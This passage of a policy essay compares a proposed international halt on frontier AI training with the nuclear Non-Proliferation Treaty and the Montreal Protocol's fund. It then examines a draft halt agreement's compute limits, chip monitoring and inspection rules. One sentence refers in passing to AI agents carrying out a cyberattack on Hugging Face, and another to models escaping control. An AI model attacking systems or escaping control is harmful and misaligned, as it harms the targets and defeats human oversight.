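The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and check that nobody diverts nuclear material into a bomb. Article III requires a country's agreement with the agency to take effect within 18 months of the start of negotiations. Article VI commits members only to pursue talks on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It specifies no timetable, number of warheads or penalty.

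Article IV was meant to make up for some of this. It recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and calls on members to help others where they can, with particular attention to developing regions. It doesn't specify how much help they should give.

The rules are also hard to change. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every state on the IAEA's governing board. A country that thought the two classes unfair could join and argue for equality, but any of the five could block the change.

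### India asks the nuclear powers to stop as well

India criticized the treaty while it was still a draft. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint text to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that included non-aligned countries. V. C. Trivedi replied for India on 28 September. His speech, in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), contains most of the criticisms that others have since made of the treaty.

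Trivedi argued that countries wanted the bomb because others had it and kept making more, so the way to stop its spread was for every country to stop making it, including those that already had it. He recalled that British and French delegates had once made the same argument, and that new nuclear powers had then appeared as they had predicted. He said a draft that restricted only the unarmed countries and let the armed ones carry on had no balance, because it set "a platitude" against "a prohibition".

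He wanted a fairly modest alternative, in which all countries would stop making nuclear weapons and existing stocks would stay at their present level. He admitted that this would leave the nuclear powers with more than enough to destroy civilisation. He would have preferred a disarmament programme, but since the nuclear powers were not ready for one, he would settle for a separate article in which they resolved to disarm.

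Trivedi took the same view of inspections. India would accept inspectors at the plants that make weapons-grade material, or wider inspections if others wanted them, as long as they applied to every country. He thought that if any countries deserved suspicion, it was those with the weapons. Some delegates said it was unrealistic to expect the superpowers to agree. Trivedi answered that it was equally unrealistic to expect unarmed countries under nuclear threat to welcome a treaty that discriminated against them.

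The critics won some concessions. The August draft had no article on disarmament or inspections, but Sweden and Mexico proposed wording for them, and the final treaty has articles on both. Yet Article VI, on disarmament, only requires states to negotiate, which India dismissed as an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it", according to Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*. Article III requires inspections for only one class of state, as Trivedi had feared.

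India's other complaint was about research. The draft also banned countries without nuclear weapons from having their own nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. The nuclear powers would supply that service instead, which Trivedi called a "super-commercial monopoly". A speaker in the Indian parliament said that July that the nuclear powers already had a monopoly of weapons, "which is bad enough", and now wanted one on research too (Lok Sabha, 1967). He thought Sweden and Brazil were equally worried.

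This was the weakest part of India's case, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. M. A. Husain, another of India's negotiators, privately called the distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable". India nevertheless used the distinction six years later, when it described its 1974 test as peaceful.

### What the Indian archives add

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, according to the IAEA. The countries that abstained included India, Brazil, Argentina, Algeria and France.

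By then India had decided not to sign. Kumar found a note from April in which Husain advised the government on how to present the refusal. He recommended against proposing amendments, because India might seem committed to signing if others accepted them. India should mention China's bomb but not make it look like the main reason, because that might lead the superpowers to offer India more protection and Indians to demand a bomb of their own. Husain doubted that a treaty about the spread of weapons was the right place for disarmament, but he recommended keeping the disarmament argument because India needed it to justify its decision.

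A committee of senior officials then instructed the delegation to vote for stronger wording on disarmament and say that it still didn't go far enough. Another official, P. N. Haksar, wrote that India should judge the treaty, like other political events, by its own interests, which included keeping the option of building a bomb.

Kumar concludes that India used idealism to disguise its national interest. The documents he cites support that for the spring of 1968, but they are less useful for judging Trivedi's proposal of the previous autumn. The superpowers never tested that proposal by agreeing to stop making weapons, which would have made it much harder for India to refuse. Because they didn't agree, Indian officials could correctly call the treaty unequal, whatever their motives. The founders of a halt would face the same difficulty if a state had privately decided to stay out. They might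 not persuade it to join, but they could avoid giving it a good argument to use with other states.

### From an argument for a freeze to an argument for the bomb

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He used a comparison that Indian diplomats had made since 1967 but drew a different conclusion. Trivedi had argued that the armed countries must stop because the rules should be equal, whereas Singh argued that India was entitled to join them since they had not stopped.

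He asked why deterrence should work for Western countries and not for India. He pointed out that many countries without nuclear weapons relied on America's, which protected NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia. He said only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. India, which lies between China and Pakistan, wanted either disarmament for all or the same security as everyone else.

Singh also blamed treaty members' decision in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely when its original 25-year term ended. He thought this had made the five arsenals permanently legitimate, and said India could otherwise have settled for being able to build a bomb without openly doing so.

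Some South Asians didn't accept this. An article in Himal Southasian argued that the threat to India had shrunk before the tests, because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved, and that India had taken "the inglorious path of the nuclear states". India's complaint about unequal treatment was also harder to accept from a government that wanted to be recognised as a nuclear power. After its tests, India announced that it would conduct no more, much as China had two years earlier.

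### The complaint from members

Most countries that dislike the treaty's two classes joined anyway. They had good reason to, because a government that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the 1995 extension partly to a belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Graham led the American effort to win the extension, so he would naturally emphasise this, but the belief does help explain why so many countries without nuclear weapons agreed to a permanent treaty.

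The decision also reduced their leverage. Until 1995 they could threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five didn't disarm. Afterwards they could still leave one by one, though this would alarm their neighbours, or complain at the conference that reviews the treaty every five years.

The latest of these conferences ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The final dispute was about Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear plants that were under IAEA inspection. Russia's occupation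 of a Ukrainian nuclear plant had prevented agreement in 2022, and a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East had done so in 2015.

The five's refusal to disarm was therefore not the only reason these conferences failed, but the five did resist. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five worked together to "methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the draft, even though the United States, Russia and China spent much of the conference criticising one another's arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what had disappeared or become weaker by the fourth revision, including criticism of the expansion and modernisation of arsenals, and the principle that a permanent treaty does not give the five a permanent right to nuclear weapons. Singh had complained that making the treaty permanent in 1995 gave them that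 right.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five nuclear-weapon states as well as the war with Iran. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said the six countries had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the five didn't keep theirs.

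China is one of the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, but it still argues as a country that is behind. When the United States proposed arms-control talks among all five, China's envoy, Sun Xiaobo, said Washington was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others and that China had no interest. China wants the country with the larger arsenal to make cuts first. It might well demand that the leader in AI also move first if it joined a halt while still behind.

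Complaints about Article IV are quieter but just as old. Non-aligned countries have long said that suppliers put undue restrictions on technology they have a right to buy. The treaty protects peaceful technology only as long as a country stays away from the bomb. The hardest cases involve enrichment, because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or, if it runs for longer, material for a bomb. At the 2026 conference the United States accused Iran of stockpiling uranium enriched to levels with no civilian purpose, and many countries wanted to mention the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

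Some members gave up on persuading the five. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, including the states that have them. It has a single class of member, as Trivedi would have wanted, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### The suppliers' club

The nonproliferation treaty leaves many details of nuclear trade to exporters. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can track the material. India's 1974 nuclear test exposed a weakness in this rule. Dawn's *What you need to know about the Nuclear Suppliers Group* says the test showed that technology sold for peaceful purposes could help build a bomb.

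According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), seven major suppliers responded by meeting in London. They included the Soviet Union as well as the United States and its allies. Commercial rivalry was part of the problem. West Germany was negotiating a large nuclear deal with Brazil under loose safeguards. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* describes a message to Kissinger, the American secretary of state, warning that news of this deal made a suppliers' group urgent. France was a major exporter and had refused to sign the treaty. Kissinger won it over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus, so that others could not force a policy on France.

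The suppliers published common guidelines in 1978. They then did little together until after the 1990–91 Gulf War, when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme persuaded them to tighten the rules. Previously, a buyer might have accepted inspectors only at the plant it was importing. Under a policy adopted in 1992, members sell nuclear items to a country that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state only if it lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes a narrow exception for supplies essential to the safe running of an existing facility. A country that wants to join the group must accept all its guidelines and win the agreement of every member, of which there are 48 according to Dawn.

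Critics understandably call the suppliers' club a cartel. Sellers who would otherwise compete meet in private, agree on terms of sale, and decide who may join them. Countries that buy from them must follow rules they didn't write. Even Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, American security scholars with no particular hostility to the group, call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel" in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

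The suppliers' group resembles a cartel more in form than in purpose. It doesn't fix prices or divide up customers, so members can still undercut one another. But they may not win a contract by asking for fewer inspections, which was the worry about West Germany's deal with Brazil. The rule also loses them sales. A country that accepts full inspections can, at least in principle, buy from any member.

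Members also argue that the buyers have agreed. In a published history, the Nuclear Suppliers Group cites the 1995 treaty conference's endorsement of its policy on full inspections as proof that the world saw the policy as vital. The endorsement is fairly strong evidence, since most of the countries at the conference were outside the group. But the suppliers had already been applying the rule for three years, and those countries could not have made anyone sell to them by rejecting it. In reply to the charge of secrecy, the group also publishes an account of its work through the IAEA.

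The group damaged its case in 2008, when it exempted India from the 1992 rule. India had not joined the treaty, had tested nuclear weapons and would not open all its facilities to inspectors. Fandom's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* records that the exemption followed three days of intense American diplomacy. In return, India formally pledged not to share sensitive nuclear technology and to keep its voluntary moratorium on tests.

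There was a case for the deal, since India would probably never have given up its weapons and the suppliers could get either some promises from it or none. But a country that had renounced the bomb in order to buy nuclear technology now saw India buy it without renouncing the bomb. The National Security Archive writes that the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime". The exception looks worse because the suppliers formed the group in response to India's first test. India and Pakistan have both applied to join, but members have refused them because they are outside the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

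A halt coalition would be tempted to make similar deals. If a large country refused to stop training frontier AI, the founders might offer it chips in return for a few promises. That could be sensible in the single case, but smaller states that had already stopped would learn that a country can gain by holding out if it is important enough.

### Fewer nuclear states, and a broken promise

The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. After India's test in 1974, American intelligence thought ten more countries had the potential and incentive to build a bomb. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did so, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left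 on their territory in return for economic and security assistance.

The treaty was only part of the reason nuclear weapons did not spread further. Bunk compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, which signals a boundary without keeping anyone out. The United States promised to protect allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed any nuclear ambitions in eastern Europe. A halt would need some equivalent, since the nuclear record suggests that governments give up a weapon more readily when someone else makes them feel safe without it.

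The record on disarmament is poor, though there has been some progress. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for almost two decades after 1968, peaked at roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and has since fallen to about 12,000. The reduction owes more to the end of the Cold War and to agreements between Washington and Moscow than to pressure from the treaty's other members. The last of those agreements, New START, has expired without a successor.

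The help given with peaceful nuclear technology has been small. In the early 2020s the IAEA asked its members for about €90 million a year in voluntary contributions for technical cooperation. Spread over some 150 countries, that is around €600,000 each. Countries have also benefited in other ways, such as through commercial sales of reactors, but this fund is the clearest measure of what members have been willing to pay for jointly. Trivedi had told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in June 1967 that help was beside the point, because India was not objecting to the draft to get something in exchange and "Nobody wants any compensation."

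The treaty has therefore limited the spread of nuclear weapons more than its critics expected, though it has fallen far short of its founders' promises to remove them. Someone who makes the cartel charge can accept both points. The bargain probably made most countries safer, but it also left five countries with a privilege the others could not end.

### A halt is closer to what India asked for

The nonproliferation treaty let its nuclear-armed founders keep making the weapons it forbade to others. An AI halt would stop the leading firms from making better models, though they would keep the ones they had, just as the nuclear powers would have kept their warheads under Trivedi's proposal. In this respect, a halt looks much more like that proposal, India's alternative to the treaty, than like the treaty itself.

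This also makes a halt easier to check. The promise in Article VI was about the future, so the five could put it off indefinitely without clearly breaking it. Inspectors could tell whether the founders were keeping a promise to stop training, provided they could get into the founders' data centres. If they could inspect only other countries' data centres, the comparison with Article III would be fair.

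An AI halt would also differ from the treaty in the value of what its founders keep. Horowitz and Kahn point out that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. They use this to argue against nuclear-style controls, but it also suggests that a country a year behind in AI when a halt began would already have most of what the leaders had, so it would be far better off than a country without the bomb was in 1968.

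But the nuclear comparison still counts against a halt in other ways. A limit on training compute set below what existing models used works rather like the date in Article IX. It separates countries that passed the line in time from those that didn't, without naming any of them. The date is at least fixed, whereas the leaders could choose a compute limit with their own latest models in mind.

A halt would also have trouble offering its own version of Article IV. In 1968 the treaty's founders could promise electricity and medical isotopes while withholding bombs, even though enrichment can produce material for both reactors and bombs. With AI, the next general model might be both the most dangerous system and the most useful one for medicine, so giving it up would also mean giving up many of the peaceful benefits. A government asked to do that would have much more to object to than Trivedi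 did when he opposed a ban on peaceful nuclear explosives, which hardly anyone ever wanted to use.

### Those who want a different model

Several AI executives have themselves recommended the nuclear example. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the IAEA as a guide, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have proposed an international agency on that scale. They mostly mean a competent body of inspectors. But the IAEA's main task comes from a treaty that requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, so anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" still has to say whose laboratories it would inspect.

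Horowitz and Kahn think the whole comparison is mistaken, mainly because an export cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers have got large numbers of them into China, and Chinese firms have strong reasons to learn to make their own. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and anyone can copy a trained model. They argue that export controls can give the leader some time but can't keep a general-purpose technology away from others for good.

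If they are right, a halt could neither lock in a lead nor keep anyone safe for long. Advocates would answer that they need to control only the largest training runs, which still take huge numbers of chips and a lot of power, and that others would have less reason to cheat if the founders stopped too. The nuclear record supports them a little, since most countries able to build a bomb chose not to, and suppliers could not have stopped all of them.

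The deeper disagreement is about what AI might become. Horowitz and Kahn write that AI is "not a weapon at all", and prefer bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though a single cyberattack does not make AI a weapon of mass destruction. They accept that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI much more like nuclear weapons, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Halt advocates think it will be too late to negotiate once the concept is proven.

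Rules modelled on those for aviation would also avoid most of the cartel charge, because aviation rules set safety standards for every country without forbidding any of them to build a better aeroplane. For the same reason, such rules could not produce a halt in AI development.

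## The ozone treaty's fund: a restriction that poorer states came to accept

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further than aviation rules do, because its members agreed to cut production of something useful and later to stop making it. It covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and solvents. The countries that began the restriction were mostly rich, and their firms made most of the world's CFCs. India and China refused to join at first, but both had joined by the end of 1992, after the founders rewrote the treaty and agreed to pay for poorer countries to give up the chemicals.

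### What India and China objected to

The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their output of CFCs. Under the UN Environment Programme's *Article 5*, a developing country using less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could take each step ten years later than the rest. In early 1989, India's chief scientific adviser on ozone put the country's production at 0.003 kilograms per person, far below that limit.

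India worried more about what would happen when the ten years ended. Rajan (1994), in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*, writes that India had a growing refrigerator industry and enough capacity to double its output of CFCs. It had sent only an observer to Montreal, and the treaty's limits on trade with non-members surprised its government. One of these limits banned developing members from exporting CFCs to non-members but let developed members continue.

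At a conference in London in March 1989, India's environment minister, Z. A. Ansari, rejected the treaty as it stood. He argued that rich countries had caused the damage over decades and should pay to repair it, under the "polluter pays" principle they already applied at home. He also objected to buying substitutes for CFCs on commercial terms from Western chemical companies, often the same ones that had sold the CFCs. He wanted a global fund to pay for the technology, while China wanted it free of charge.

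Suspicion of the companies was reasonable. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that leading chemical firms such as DuPont and ICI helped shape governments' negotiating positions. Rajan also cites a 1988 notice in which the American government predicted "sizeable windfalls" for CFC producers, because limits on output would make the chemicals scarce and raise their price. The government warned that firms might delay the substitutes to profit from the high prices for longer. The treaty could thus have had the effect of a cartel in the ordinary economic sense, at least for a while.

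### Ten years' grace and a fund

The founders needed India and China because their own cuts would achieve little if two countries with over a third of the world's people went on to make CFCs on a Western scale. India also had reasons to settle. The evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone had grown stronger, though India's scientists had been cautious about the danger and some officials had dismissed skin cancer from ultraviolet light as a white man's problem. Ansari himself said that "when Doomsday comes, we are not going to be spared". And when India proposed in 1989 to free developing countries from all limits on CFC use, even other developing countries would not support it.

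The talks then turned to money. In June 1989 India estimated its costs at $2 billion, including $1.2 billion to redesign plants and produce substitutes. The rest was for running costs over ten years. A study for UNEP put the cost to all developing countries at $2 billion or more. The figures were rough, but they gave negotiators a starting point for bargaining. Rich countries wanted every member to contribute to a fund, partly because paying for it alone would look like compensation and encourage similar demands elsewhere. Developing countries wanted rich countries to pay in proportion to their past CFC use.

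Members reached a deal in London in June 1990, recorded in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Developed countries would end their use of CFCs by 2000, and developing countries kept their ten-year delay. A new Multilateral Fund would meet developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without the banned chemicals. This could include converting a factory, retraining its workers, importing substitutes and paying for patents. Contributions had to come on top of other aid. Developed countries and a few better-off developing ones, such as Singapore, would pay according to the UN's scale of dues, with no country paying more than a quarter. The American share came to about $13.3 million a year.

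The Fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. UNEP's *Annex IV* allowed up to $80 million more as other countries joined. It did not name those countries, but UNEP had earlier discussed a larger budget for a group that included India, China and Brazil. In June 1991 members welcomed China's announcement that it would join and raised the Fund to $200 million, according to the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1991). India joined the treaty in 1992 (NRDC, *Implementing the Kigali Amendment*), and by that December the Fund stood at $240 million (Hansard, 1992).

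India and China also won a clause stating that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on whether the money and technology arrived. A country that did not get enough help could notify the other members, who would have to consider its case at their next meeting, and nobody could start proceedings against it in the meantime. The nonproliferation treaty had never given its unarmed members such protection. Under the amended ozone treaty, the founders could not put off their side of the bargain, as the nuclear powers have done with disarmament, and still hold poorer countries to theirs. The London meeting also extended the ban on exporting to non-members to cover developed countries, which removed the inequality India had complained about.

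India's delegate said in London that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. That August the environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told parliament's upper house that the treaty's members had "largely accepted" India's position (Rajya Sabha, 1990). But in July, Rajan records, she had said that India could not have stayed out for long and might later have been "forced to sign it without any concessions". Poorer states accepted the ban partly because it had become fairer and partly because refusing would have exposed them to costly trade restrictions. Those restrictions therefore deserve some of the credit that the treaty's admirers give to the Fund.

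### Who can block a payment

Rich countries provide nearly all the Fund's money but do not control its spending. An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven developed countries oversees spending, and each group chooses its own members. The committee tries to reach consensus first. If it fails, UNEP's *Annex X* requires a two-thirds majority overall that includes a majority of each group.

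If all 14 members vote on a grant to convert a refrigerator factory in India, the grant needs ten votes (two-thirds of 14, rounded up), including at least four from each group.

| Developing countries in favour | Developed countries in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, because most developed countries are against |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, because the total is below two-thirds |
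| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails, because most developing countries are against |

Any four members of the same group can block the grant, as can any five members of the committee, so no country can block it alone. Despite its money, the United States would need the support of three other developed countries or any four other members.

The rule about groups adds little in a committee this evenly divided, and it protects both groups about equally. A two-thirds vote would already need at least three members from each group, and the rule raises that to four. It makes much more difference at the full meeting of treaty members, which sets the Fund's overall policy under the same voting requirements. If 144 developing countries and 53 others all voted, a two-thirds majority would be 132, so the developing countries could reach it by themselves. The rule about groups means they would also have to win over 27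 of the others, so in the full meeting it mostly protects the countries that pay.

Rich countries had several reasons to share control of the fund. Rajan thinks they were keen to get every developing country into the treaty, and that it made sense to consult the countries the fund existed only to help. At that stage of the talks, rich countries also expected every member to contribute. In exchange for sharing control, they avoided one vote per country, which would have given developing countries an automatic majority. Developing countries gained similar protection over the bans themselves. Under the original treaty, rich countries could in effect veto changes to the phase-out schedules. By the end of 1989, negotiators had broadly agreed that such changes would also need the support of most of the developing countries voting.

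### What the money bought

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund had paid out about $3.9 billion by 2025 and helped 144 developing countries. Those countries have completely phased out CFCs and several other groups of chemicals. The Fund counts 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption ended since 1991, with each chemical weighted by how much it damages ozone. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an environmental group, reports that the world has almost entirely phased out nearly 100 ozone-damaging gases and their replacements.

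Even without the Fund, a factory in India or Malaysia would probably have given up CFCs eventually, as its suppliers stopped making them and its customers abroad stopped buying. But the Fund made it possible to set a firm date for poorer countries without asking them to pay for meeting it. Its budget has grown from $160 million in its first three years to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund. That is around $320 million a year, roughly three times what the IAEA asked its members to give for peaceful nuclear cooperation in the early 2020s.

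Complaints about money and patents continued for years after India joined. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that India had received just over $10 million, although it had expected the Fund to pay about $2 billion. India had also wanted rich countries to be obliged to transfer technology, but according to The Hindu it failed to secure this after China softened its position. The final text only obliged members to take "every practicable step" to transfer technology on fair terms. Chemical companies had argued that they had spent millions of dollars on their research and should not have to give it away to competitors who could then undercut them.

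The Indian magazine Down To Earth reports in *A case of myopia?* that a multinational quoted one company $25 million for the technology to make HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not destroy ozone, although estimates put its actual cost at no more than $8 million. The magazine adds that the Fund did not cover the high cost of patents and royalties. Members had included both in a list of payable costs adopted in 1990, but the list was only indicative, and the committee decided what to pay. The magazine's *The gas game* says developing countries turned instead to HCFCs, cheaper substitutes that still do some damage to ozone. They then had to begin phasing those out too, and the Fund expects them to finish by 2030.

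But the Western companies' lead did not last. Developed countries made most HFCs at first, but by 2015 China and India made half the world's supply, according to C2ES (2015), an American climate research group. The treaty had banned the old chemicals and left everyone free to learn to make the new ones. Under an AI halt, a country that was behind could not catch up this way, because the halt would ban the very technology it wanted to learn.

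### Why AI is harder to pay for

Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which chemical kept it cold. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Accord Spurs Drive on Global Heating* (1990) attributes the London agreement largely to practical substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals being nearly ready. AI tools permitted under a halt could do some of what a better general model would do, such as reading medical scans, but nobody has a safe substitute for all its abilities, and a halt would be unnecessary if one existed.

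Because AI has no substitute, it is less plausible that AI companies would support a halt to gain a new market. DuPont, by contrast, could stop selling CFCs and sell something else to the same customers.

The bill would also be much harder to calculate. A government could add up the cost of idle data centres, unneeded chips and cancelled training projects, and the budget of India's AI programme would be a reasonable place to start. The bigger loss would be whatever future models might have done for India's hospitals, schools and industry, and no one knows what that is worth. Someone who expects those models to escape control might think India was losing nothing, while someone who expects them to be safe might put the loss at many times the country's present income. They would have to resolve their disagreement about the danger before they could agree on a price.

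Members of the ozone treaty agreed on a list of costs and paid for those, without trying to value everything a country might have built with CFCs. The founders of a halt could do the same, perhaps through one of the proposed AI funds, but a country that cared mainly about future models would not be compensated for its largest loss.

Donors might be hard to persuade to support a similar fund for AI, judging by the conditions the United States set for the ozone fund. It wanted "conclusive scientific evidence" of the cause and the threat, a programme that could reasonably be expected to solve the problem, and costs that were limited and fairly predictable. Ozone depletion met these conditions, but the danger from superhuman AI would fail at least the first today, and a promise to compensate countries for lost AI capability would fail the third.

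### A grace period under a halt

The closest equivalent to the treaty's ten-year delay would let other states keep training models for some years after the leading states stopped, at least until they reached today's frontier. India or Brazil could then build a serious national model, and the halt would do less to preserve the starting ranking of states. This would answer the lock-in charge more directly than money could.

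The delay was fairly safe for ozone because the damage depended on the total amount of CFCs released. India made less than half a percent of the world's supply, so it could increase its output for a while without cancelling out cuts elsewhere. Advocates of an AI halt fear that a single model could cause a catastrophe, wherever someone trained it, so they could not treat a small share of the world's training as a small share of the risk. They also could not copy the limit per person, since that would entitle the most populous countries to the largest and most dangerous training runs.

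A grace period that stopped at today's frontier would be less risky, because models that capable already exist. But if training methods kept improving, a cap in FLOP would not hold a newcomer at the present level for long. The hardware would also be a problem, because the 50,000 chips that the Diffusion Rule allowed a middle-tier country could reach 10²⁵ operations in about six days, under the assumptions used earlier. Inspectors would have to make sure that a country with permission for the first run did not continue training beyond it.

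Founders could more safely delay other duties. A country with few advanced chips might get several years to register them and train its own inspectors, while the leading states opened their data centres to inspection at once. But that country would still have to give up training frontier models on the same day as everyone else.

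## A draft halt agreement: the same limits and inspections for everyone

The agreement that MIRI drafted in November 2025 gives poorer countries no grace period. They would face the same limit on training as the United States and China, and would have the same 120 days to move their AI chips into monitored sites. The draft is the fullest public text of a halt, so it is the best available test of whether identical rules would answer the cartel charge. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer it as an illustration for governments to rework. They call its numbers guesses and concede that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist yet.

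### Where the lines fall

| Activity | Rule for every member |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² FLOP and those limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in declared, monitored sites |

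Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would come near the chip limit. A cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring could reach 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, where the main ban begins.

Some well-known models already exceed the main training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were over the limit, and nobody would have to delete them. The two named here are open-weight, so a university in Nairobi could keep running them, even though they took four or five times as much computing as it could legally use to train its own model. It could also adapt one to Swahili, as long as the extra training stayed below 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of what gpt-oss-120B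 took. The bigger inequality would be between these free models and the best closed ones, which their owners would keep.

Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit in two years could produce a model as capable as one that takes nine times as much computing today.

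The draft's restrictions on research would stop followers from using that trend to catch up without breaking the limit. They cover training methods, chips and ways of spreading training across many small sites. A technical body would decide which projects it would only monitor and which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here.

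The restriction on chip research could weigh more on countries like China, which is still building up its own supply chain for advanced AI chips. The draft restricts "advancements" in making such chips but doesn't specify whether that includes a Chinese factory learning to do what TSMC already does. If it does, China would be promising to stay dependent on foreign suppliers.

### Finding the chips

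Each state would first have to find the chips in its own territory, starting with the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues want clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents monitored on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. The main text allows 120 days for everything, but an appendix more realistically allows two years for the smallest clusters.

Sales records would show who had bought chips. Satellites can spot the power lines and waste heat of a large data centre, and inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which also use a lot of power, to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. Interviews with technicians who install cooling systems could also help. Some chips would be hard to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

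Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would monitor the sites continuously, in person or with tamper-proof cameras and power meters, to make sure nobody was training a prohibited model. If they couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the coalition approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and might have to do so up to 20 times a year. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, and place auditors inside organisations that seemed risky. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the top AI companies together employ only about 5,000 researchers.

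### Two countries' inspectors

American and Chinese data centres would have to accept all of these inspections, whereas the nonproliferation treaty requires no inspections of its five nuclear powers. An American company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would have to show its code and data and use only approved methods. It would then need written permission from a Chinese inspector in its data centre. Sites that had trained frontier models might be inspected most closely, because they would be the most useful for cheating.

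But the draft gives countries unequal roles in inspections. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10²² operations, wherever it took place. An American company would need permission from one foreign government and a Brazilian company from two, while Brazil would have no say over American runs. The draft sets no deadline for inspectors to approve or reject a run.

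The technical body would also have to share everything it learned with the US and Chinese governments, but would have no such duty to anyone else. Both governments, whose countries have large AI industries, would therefore see the details of everyone's training projects.

Challenge inspections would need the consent of both the American and Chinese governments, and nothing in the draft stops either from refusing an inspection on its own territory. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Virginia that Brazil had asked for, while Brazil could object to particular inspectors but couldn't stop an inspection in São Paulo. An American refusal would alarm China, which could investigate with its own satellites and spies, but that would not help Brazil much.

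Military and intelligence data centres could get lighter checks. All members could use this exception, not only the founders, but it would most help countries with a lot of secret computing, which are likely to include the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that the exception could hurt the agreement if other countries thought it unfair.

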